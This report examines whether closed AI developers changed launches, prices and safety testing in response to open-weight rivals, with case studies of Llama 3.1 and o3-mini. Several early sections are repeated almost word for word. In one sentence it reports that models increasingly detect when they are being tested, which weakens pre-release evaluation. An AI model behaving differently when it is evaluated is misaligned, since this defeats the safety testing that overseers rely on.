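# How closed AI developers changed launches, prices and safety testing when strong open models appeared

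## Closed developers, open-weight rivals and the releases that mattered

A closed AI developer sells access to its strongest models but does not publish their weights, the numbers that make them work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2024 they have competed with companies that publish weights for anyone to download, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. In that time the closed developers have launched models, cut prices, made paid features free and published open models of their own, sometimes within days of a rival's release. People disagree about how much of this was a response to the open models, and about whether safety testing suffered as a result.

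### Weights, access and tokens

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model predicts text well, and their final values hold most of what the model has learned. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can use GPT or Claude but can't download them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with the necessary hardware can then run the model or train it further. The hardware requirements can be substantial. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

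Open weights are not the same as open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model or study how it was made. Few developers release that much. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference hardly matters for competition, because a company needs only the weights to sell a model's answers.

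Businesses that build products on a closed model use it through an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns the model's output. They pay by the token, a unit of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Sellers quote one price per million tokens of input and a higher one per million tokens of output. At Kimi K3's launch prices of $3 and $15, a request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 4.5 cents. Ordinary users mostly use the same models through chat products such as ChatGPT, either free or by subscription.

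### Why a download puts pressure on a seller of access

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it. It can therefore charge well above the cost of running the chips, and it needs that margin to help pay for training the next model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable machines can download them and sell access without having to recover the cost of training. These hosts can profitably undercut one another as long as the price exceeds the running cost, so the price should fall towards that cost.

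This affects closed developers only indirectly, because nobody else can host their models. But a customer who finds the open model usable will pay at most its price plus the value of the closed model's extra quality. That extra value shrinks as the open model gets closer in quality.

Giving the weights away can still make sense for a company. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in an interview with Krywko that outside hosts in effect lend such a company their machines while it keeps selling its own subscriptions and API access.

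In practice, the price does not automatically drop to cost. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven hosts offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Most of them charged exactly what Moonshot charged, though one day is too soon to judge. The licence may also be a factor. A hosting business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its revenue, combined with its affiliates', passes $20 million in twelve months. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, only required large commercial users to display the model's name.

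A strong open model does not automatically take paying customers away. The analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it drew in January 2025, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Consistent with that account, Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers are presumably the ones who find switching easiest, and in Mozilla's survey of software developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

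### Five open releases

No published measure covers all five releases that matter most here, so the table below uses three. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), runs its own tests, some of which use problems no developer has seen.

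| Model and developer | Weights public | Distance from the best closed model of the day | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 days behind | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 130 days behind | Raschka |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 11 July 2025 | 7 ECI points behind xAI's Grok 4 (140.6 against 147.4) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | About 8 months behind; about 2 on DeepSeek's own figures | CAISI |
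| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 95 days behind | Raschka |

Counting back from the three dates in Raschka's rows gives the release dates of three OpenAI models: GPT-4o for Llama 3.1, o1-preview for R1 and GPT-5.5 for K3. "Behind" here means that a comparable model became available as a free download two to four months after OpenAI began selling the best one available.

Kimi K2 was further off. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, out since 31 January 2025, scores 141.6 on the ECI, so K2 arrived more than five months after a closed model had passed its level. (That compares central estimates. The uncertainty range for K2 alone runs from 137 to 147, so the lag could be a good deal shorter.)

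Measurements disagree most about DeepSeek V4. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing results, places V4 near GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

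To combine such scores into one number, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the abilities to all the results at once gives V4 a score of 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day before V4, a score of 1260. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times V4's.

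Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, so competitors could study the model and react to it before anyone else could host it. Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3*, acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. How close an open model comes to closed ones depends a good deal on what a customer wants it for. K3 beat both rivals in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but it trailed in cyberattack skills. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in joint tests by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

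### How large the gap is now

By the newest figure, open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on the index that Raschka uses, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. A closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November. It grows by one day every day until the next strong open release shortens it, so the figure depends on the date of measurement.

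Epoch AI gets round this by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model so far and measured how much earlier closed models had reached the same level. The average gap was four months, or 8 ECI points. The criterion is generous, because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the average gap rises to six months. Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so this measure shows no sign that the gap was closing by the spring of 2026.

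Mozilla reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, by a different method in September 2026. It used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and rates them by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore corresponds to a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can. Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not rely on that projection, because Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction, and the lags at release that Raschka lists (71, 130, 95 and 64 days) show no steady decline.

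## Closed developers, open-weight rivals and the releases that mattered

Closed AI developers sell access to their strongest models but keep the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2024 they have competed with companies that publish weights for anyone to download, including Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai in China. Since then, the closed developers have launched models, cut prices, made paid features free and published open models of their own, sometimes within days of a rival's release. People disagree about how much of this responded to the open models and whether safety testing suffered as a result.

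### Weights, access and tokens

A large language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A model has billions or trillions of them, and their final values hold most of what it has learned. American laboratories generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can query GPT or Claude but cannot download a copy (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model or train it further. The hardware needed can be substantial. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

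Open weights are not the same as open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model or study how it was made. Few developers release both. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This distinction hardly matters for competition, because a company needs only the weights to sell a model's answers.

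Businesses that build products on a closed model use it through an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns the model's output. They pay by the token, the unit of text a model processes, which is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Sellers quote one price per million input tokens and a higher price per million output tokens. At Kimi K3's launch prices of $3 and $15, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 4.5 cents. Ordinary users mostly use the same models in chat products such as ChatGPT, through a subscription or on a free tier.

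### Why a download puts pressure on a seller of access

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, so it can charge well above the cost of running the chips. It needs that margin to help pay for training the next model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control. Any company with suitable machines can download the model and sell access to it, without having to recover any training costs. As long as the price exceeds the running cost, another host can undercut it and still make money, so the price should fall towards the running cost.

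This affects closed developers indirectly, since nobody can download their models. But a customer who finds the open model usable will pay at most its price plus whatever the closed model's extra quality is worth to them. That premium shrinks as the open model gets closer in quality.

Giving the weights away can still make sense for the company that does it. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Krywko, argues that when other companies host an open model, they in effect add to the developer's computing capacity, while the developer continues to sell subscriptions and API access.

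Publishing a model's weights does not necessarily bring its price down to cost. When Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison counted seven hosts offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and most of them charged exactly what Moonshot charged. It is too soon to judge from one day's prices. The licence may also help explain the matching prices, because a hosting business whose revenue, with its affiliates', exceeds $20 million in twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A year earlier, the licence for Kimi K2 had asked large commercial users only to display the model's name.

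A strong open model does not automatically take paying customers away, either. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it drew in January 2025, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Consistent with this account, Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. But OpenRouter's customers presumably find it easiest to switch models, and in Mozilla's survey of software developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

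### Five open releases

Three published measures together cover the five main open releases, though none covers all five alone. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), runs its own tests, some of them on unpublished problems.

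| Model and developer | Weights public | Distance from the best closed model of the day | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 71 days behind | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 130 days behind | Raschka |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 11 July 2025 | 7 ECI points behind xAI's Grok 4 (140.6 against 147.4) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 24 April 2026 | About 8 months behind; about 2 on DeepSeek's own figures | CAISI |
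| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 27 July 2026 | 95 days behind | Raschka |

In Raschka's rows, "behind" seems to mean the time since the release of a comparable OpenAI model. Counting back from the dates gives the release days of GPT-4o for Llama 3.1, o1-preview for R1 and GPT-5.5 for K3. Each time, a model comparable to a leading paid one became free to download two to four months after the paid model's release.

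Kimi K2 was further off. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini, out since 31 January 2025, scores 141.6 on the ECI, so K2 arrived more than five months after a closed model had passed its level. (That compares central estimates. The uncertainty range for K2 alone runs from 137 to 147, so the lag could be a good deal shorter.)

Measurements disagree more about DeepSeek V4 than about any other release. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks in advance, places V4 near GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and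 GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI combines such scores into one number using a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the abilities to all the results at once gives V4 a score of 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4, a score of 1260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times V4's.

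Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, so competitors could study and react to it before anyone else could host it. How close K3 came to the best closed models depended a good deal on the task. Moonshot concedes in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 nonetheless beat both in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, as Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested its cyberattack skills, and reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

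### How large the gap is now

At the latest measurement, on 3 December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points on the index that Raschka uses, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November. The figure depends on the date of measurement because the lag grows by one day every day until the next strong open release reduces it.

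Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model so far and measured how much earlier closed models had reached that level. The average lag was four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI uses a generous criterion, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so on this measure the gap was not closing in the first half of 2026.

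In September 2026 Mozilla reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, with a different method. It used data from METR, an organisation that rates AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured as the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed model can take on tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74). Mozilla also found faster growth for open models, with a doubling every 3.9 months. Little weight should be given to the projection from these rates that open models would draw level in about eleven months, because Mozilla describes its computation as a simplified reproduction and Raschka's lags at release (71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro) show no steady decline.

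Security tests tend to give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. A UK AISI analysis, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI warns that its general average may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder towards the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Customers can ignore unreleased models, so three to four months seems about right for commercial pressure, but the longer lags are a better guide to dangerous capabilities.

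### From the end of training to launch

Before releasing a model, a closed developer tests a checkpoint, a saved version that may differ from the one it releases, for the dangerous capabilities listed in its safety framework, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. External evaluators such as METR or UK AISI may get access for a limited period, called the testing window. The developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output, then describes the tests in a system card and launches the model. These steps overlap, and a bad result can send the model back a stage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. They also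 find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested.

Safety testing takes time, and a company that fears losing customers to a free model has a reason to do less of it. The claim to examine is therefore that open releases made closed developers launch sooner, with less safety testing.

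## Telling a response from a coincidence: the Llama 3.1 case

Calling a price cut a response to a rival's release means that the developer would not have made the cut, or not then, if the rival had released nothing. Most of the public evidence for such claims consists of dates. For example, an open model comes out, a closed developer cuts a price two weeks later, and reporters connect the two. They may be right, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have charged without Llama 3.1.

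The words "or not then" cover changes in timing. A company that planned to launch a model in March but launches it in February because of a rival has responded, even if the rival had no influence on the model itself. A company can also respond by enlarging a change it had already planned. If it halves a price that it would otherwise have cut by a fifth, only the extra cut is a response.

### Four tests

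Four questions help to sort the indirect evidence:

1. Timing: did the developer act after the open release, or after it firmly knew that the release was coming?
2. Prior plans: had the developer already planned the act?
3. Stated reason: did the company, or people inside it, give the rival's release as a reason?
4. Other causes: would something else explain the act equally well?

A developer cannot have been responding to a rival's release that it did not yet know was coming. We can be confident that it knew if the rival had already announced the release, or if there is evidence from insiders or documents that the developer expected it. A press leak is weaker evidence, because leaks are often wrong.

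Passing the timing test shows little, because open releases are so frequent. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) lists 47 major releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them with open weights, or about one open release every 42 days. If open releases and closed developers' acts both fell on random days, about 15% of the acts would come within a week after an open release and 28% within two weeks (1 − e^(−14/42) = 0.28). The true figures are probably higher, because the list leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and some other Chinese developers. Björkegren studies how bond yields move around these releases, and can treat the movements as effects only by assuming that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields. It is harder to defend assuming that open release dates are unrelated to other influences on closed developers, because AI companies follow one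 another's release schedules.

Evidence of a prior plan, such as a dated promise or customers who already have the product, shows that a rival's release did not cause the developer's action, though it may still have changed the date or terms. For example, OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek-R1 came out, but had announced it the month before. Finding no plan proves little, because companies seldom publish their pricing plans.

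A company's stated reasons can overstate or understate a rival's influence. A chief executive who credits a rival in a post may be trying to win over the rival's admirers, or to draw attention to a launch that was coming anyway. One who denies any influence may not want customers to conclude that a free product can force prices down. A statement is stronger evidence if the speaker made it privately, against their own interest, or with details that others can check, such as the day the company changed a launch date. Silence is weak evidence either way, because companies hardly ever name a rival as the reason for a price.

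The usual alternative causes are a closed competitor, cheaper computing, a price trend already under way, and an ordinary launch promotion. A detail that fits only one explanation helps identify the cause. For example, if a new price is exactly half of one competitor's, that competitor was probably the target. But a price cut can have several causes, so evidence that Google gave OpenAI a reason to cut prices does not rule out Meta as another reason.

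### Three grades of evidence

Timing, prior plans and stated reasons together decide how strong the evidence for a response is:

- Stated and dated: the company or an insider gave the open release as a reason, and records place the act after the release or after firm knowledge of it.
- Dated only: records place the act after the release or firm knowledge of it, and no earlier plan is on record, but nobody inside the company gave the release as a reason.
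- Inferred by commentators: outsiders see a response, but the act came too early or the company had already planned it.

Other causes don't change the grade, but they affect how much a reader can conclude from it. A price cut graded "dated only" is poor evidence of pressure from open models if it was obviously aimed at a closed competitor.

### What Meta released, and why

Llama 3.1 was strong enough to worry developers selling access to closed models. Its largest version, with 405 billion parameters, scores 128 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with GPT-4o and two points below Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At its release it ranked second of the 67 models in Epoch AI's records, according to the organization's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

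More than 25 companies offered services for the model on the first day, and some hosts soon undercut others. Together AI opened at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4o. Within 48 hours DeepInfra was offering input at $2.70, according to AI News, a newsletter that tracked the summer's price changes. Microsoft charged more than Together AI, at $5.33 and $16, according to *Prices Tumble*, a review of 2024 by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

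In *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta gave reasons for releasing the model openly that went well beyond undercutting OpenAI. It argued that open models give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, and that openness was good for developers and for Meta. It wanted open access to become the industry standard, so it asked other companies to comment on a common interface for building on Llama and changed the licence to let developers use Llama's output to improve other models. Meta also competed on price, citing tests by Artificial Analysis to claim that Llama models were among the cheapest per token in the industry.

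These reasons deserve the same caution as anyone else's. A year later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

### GPT-4o mini, five days before Llama 3.1

OpenAI and Google made four moves within about four weeks that could count as responses. The table lists prices per million tokens, input first.

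| Date in 2024 | Act | Old or normal price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July | OpenAI launches GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 / $1.50 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | $0.15 / $0.60 |
| 23 July | Meta publishes Llama 3.1 | | Free to download |
| 23 July | OpenAI opens fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini | $3 per million training tokens | Free up to 2 million tokens a day |
| 6 August | OpenAI releases a cheaper version of GPT-4o | $5 / $15 | $2.50 / $10 |
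| 12 August (announced 8 August) | Google cuts Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.35 / $1.05 | $0.075 / $0.30 |

GPT-4o mini came out before Llama 3.1, so it could be a response only if OpenAI anticipated Meta's release. VentureBeat wrote on launch day that OpenAI seemed to have designed the move to pre-empt Meta. A Meta employee had given the release date to the technology news site The Information, and DailyAI's *Meta to launch multimodal Llama 3 400B ‘soon’ but not in EU* (2024) repeated it on 18 July. But the date was a leak, and The Decoder's *Meta launches largest Llama model complete with weights* noted that there had been rumours that Meta would keep the weights private. Meta itself had been hinting at the model since April, when it published preliminary test scores.

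The leak might have moved OpenAI's launch by a few days, but it can hardly have led OpenAI to build GPT-4o mini, because two companies, Ramp and Superhuman, were already testing the model. OpenAI's head of product for the API told VentureBeat that Ramp was using it to sort receipts.

The competitors OpenAI named in *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, were both closed models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 82.0%, compared with 77.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 73.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. It was also cheaper than either.

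Older open models may have influenced the launch of GPT-4o mini. *Mini but Mighty*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that OpenAI told TechCrunch the model was roughly the size of Flash, Haiku and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Meta had released that small Llama in April. DeepSeek had released its open V2 model in May and soon cut the price to $0.14 and $0.28. Either model is more likely than the 405-billion-weight Llama to have prompted OpenAI to release a small, cheap model.

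### Free fine-tuning on the same day

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. On 23 July, OpenAI began offering it for GPT-4o mini to customers in its two highest usage tiers, with two million free training tokens a day until 23 September, according to *Customize GPT-4o Mini with Fine-Tuning* (2024), a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The offer came hours after Meta released Llama 3.1. VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had "fired back", but allowed that the timing might be a coincidence.

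This reading has some support. Meta was advertising Llama as a model that developers could customise, and free fine-tuning made a closed model more attractive in that respect. OpenAI had said on 18 July that fine-tuning would arrive "in the coming days", but had not said that any of it would be free. Its earlier plan therefore explains why it offered fine-tuning, but not why it made some of it free.

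But the discount was small. Training normally cost $3 per million tokens, according to OpenAI's price page as quoted in a later forum thread, *Is fine-tuning of the GPT-40 mini model free until October 31st?* (2024). Each organisation could therefore save at most $6 a day, or $378 over the 63 days of the original offer. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for the full GPT-4o in August, it made a similar offer of a million free training tokens a day, also until 23 September (VentureBeat, 2024). It later extended both offers to 31 October. The repetition makes the discount look like an ordinary launch promotion, though the July offer may have set the pattern for the August one. The Decoder's *OpenAI slashes fine-tuning costs for GPT-4o mini with special limited-time offer* (2024) attributed the discount to a wider price war among many providers, some of them open.

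### The August price cuts

Two weeks after Llama 3.1, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that cost half as much for input and a third less for output. The price of a request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens fell from 6.5 cents to 3.5 cents. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) is mostly about a feature that makes the model's output fit a fixed format. It covers the price in one sentence near the end, and OpenAI gave no reason for the cut.

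Work on the feature seems to have started before Llama 3.1 came out. A sample response in the announcement has the timestamp 1721596428, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, which works out to the evening of 21 July. (OpenAI may have edited the sample, and a working feature does not reveal when the company settled on the price.)

Commentators mostly pointed to competition from Google. Neowin's *OpenAI cuts GPT-4o prices, launches Structured Outputs amidst price war with Google* compared the new price with the $3.50 and $10.50 that Google charged for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The week before, an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had overtaken OpenAI to reach first place on the LMSYS leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. But OpenAI's new input price of $2.50 was also just below the $2.70 that DeepInfra charged for Llama 3.1 405B, so the price is consistent with a response to either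 Google or Llama.

OpenAI's prices were already falling before Llama 3.1. At a ratio of four input tokens to one output token, GPT-4 cost $36 per million tokens at its launch in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $7 in May 2024, a fall of about 75% a year. At that rate the price would have reached about $5 by 6 August, when OpenAI charged $4, so the earlier trend accounts for roughly two thirds of the cut from $7. This baseline is rough because companies change prices in jumps, and earlier open models may have helped drive the trend. Lower running costs probably contributed too. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the August cuts, credits new efficiencies as well as competition.

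Google's price cut is easier to explain without Meta. *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced reductions of 78% for input and 71% for output, and the only reason it gave was that Google wanted to make the model "even more affordable". The new input and output prices were exactly half of GPT-4o mini's. They also matched what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini when customers accepted a delay of up to 24 hours, as Willison pointed out that day in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop* (2024). Neowin's *Google slashes Gemini 1.5 Flash prices, igniting LLM price war* (2024) describes OpenAI undercutting Flash and Google then undercutting OpenAI, and presents Llama 3.1 as one more difficulty for small AI companies.

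Anthropic faced the same open model and the same cheaper rivals. On 8 August, Willison still listed Claude 3 Haiku at $0.25 for input and $1.25 for output, more than three times Google's new input price and four times its output price. Google cut prices again in September, more than halving the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*).

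Neither OpenAI nor Google gave Llama 3.1 as a reason for any of these acts, so none is graded "stated and dated". The table lists the fine-tuning launch and the free tokens separately because OpenAI had promised only the launch.

| Act | After Llama 3.1? | Already planned? | Likeliest other cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | No, but the date had leaked | Yes, customers were testing it | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku | Inferred by commentators |
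| Fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini | Yes, by hours | Yes, promised on 18 July | Normal product schedule | Inferred by commentators |
| Free training tokens | Yes, by hours | No record of it | Launch promotion | Dated only |
| GPT-4o price cut | Yes, by 14 days | Feature probably; no record for the price | Gemini 1.5 Pro and falling costs | Dated only |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash price cut | Yes, by 16 days | No record of it | GPT-4o mini | Dated only |

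Of the five, the GPT-4o cut is the most likely to have been a response to Llama 3.1, at least in part. Customers paying $5 for GPT-4o's input could by then get a model with the same score on Epoch AI's index for little more than half as much, and OpenAI had good reason to notice. Public records don't show how much of the cut this explains.

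## Earlier launches, and launches held back

A company accelerates a launch when it releases a product earlier than it had planned. Measuring how much earlier requires a plan that predates the rival's release. A company can release products in quick succession without accelerating any of them. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, for instance, but may have released both on schedule. A company can also announce a coming product while reporters are writing about a rival's, to get attention, without delivering it to customers any sooner.

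Launch plans are rarely precise enough to compare closely with actual launch dates. AI companies tend to name a month or promise something in a few weeks, and they often miss even that. A rival's release might therefore lead a company to launch on time when it would otherwise have been late, and comparing the planned and actual dates would not reveal that response.

### o3-mini, eleven days after R1

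The best-known possible example of an earlier launch is o3-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released it eleven days after DeepSeek published R1. Between the two releases, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "pull up some releases", meaning to bring them forward.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI previews o3 and o3-mini; Altman expects o3-mini "around the end of January" |
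| 4 January 2025 | OpenAI opens a near-final version to outside attackers |
| 17 January | Altman writes that the model is final and will ship in about "a couple of weeks" |
| 20 January | DeepSeek publishes R1 |
| 28 January | Altman promises to "pull up some releases" |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini |

The end-of-January date for o3-mini was public a month before R1. Quartz reported it from the December preview, along with Altman's plan to release the full o3 shortly afterwards. On 17 January, three days before R1 and two weeks before the end of the month, Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* repeated the date. Windows Central (2025) printed Altman's post from the same day, in which he thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested the model and wrote that the release process was beginning.

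Altman also wrote in that post that OpenAI would launch o3-mini in ChatGPT and the API at the same time, because users had asked for it. OpenAI had decided this before R1 came out, so the simultaneous launch was not a reaction to R1.

The model was nearly finished by then. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) reports that on 4 January it put a near-final checkpoint on the Gray Swan Arena, a site where people try to get past models' safeguards. The launched version used the same base model, with small improvements from further training. OpenAI had also invited outside researchers to apply by 10 January for early access to its next models, according to its *Early access for safety testing*.

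The main contrary evidence is a Wired report that OpenAI brought the date forward because of R1. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) relays the claim but doesn't give the original date. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear*, OpenAI maintained that o3-mini came out on its original schedule. Both accounts could be true. If OpenAI's staff had been working towards, say, 4 February, a launch on 31 January would have been earlier than they planned but still on time by the public schedule.

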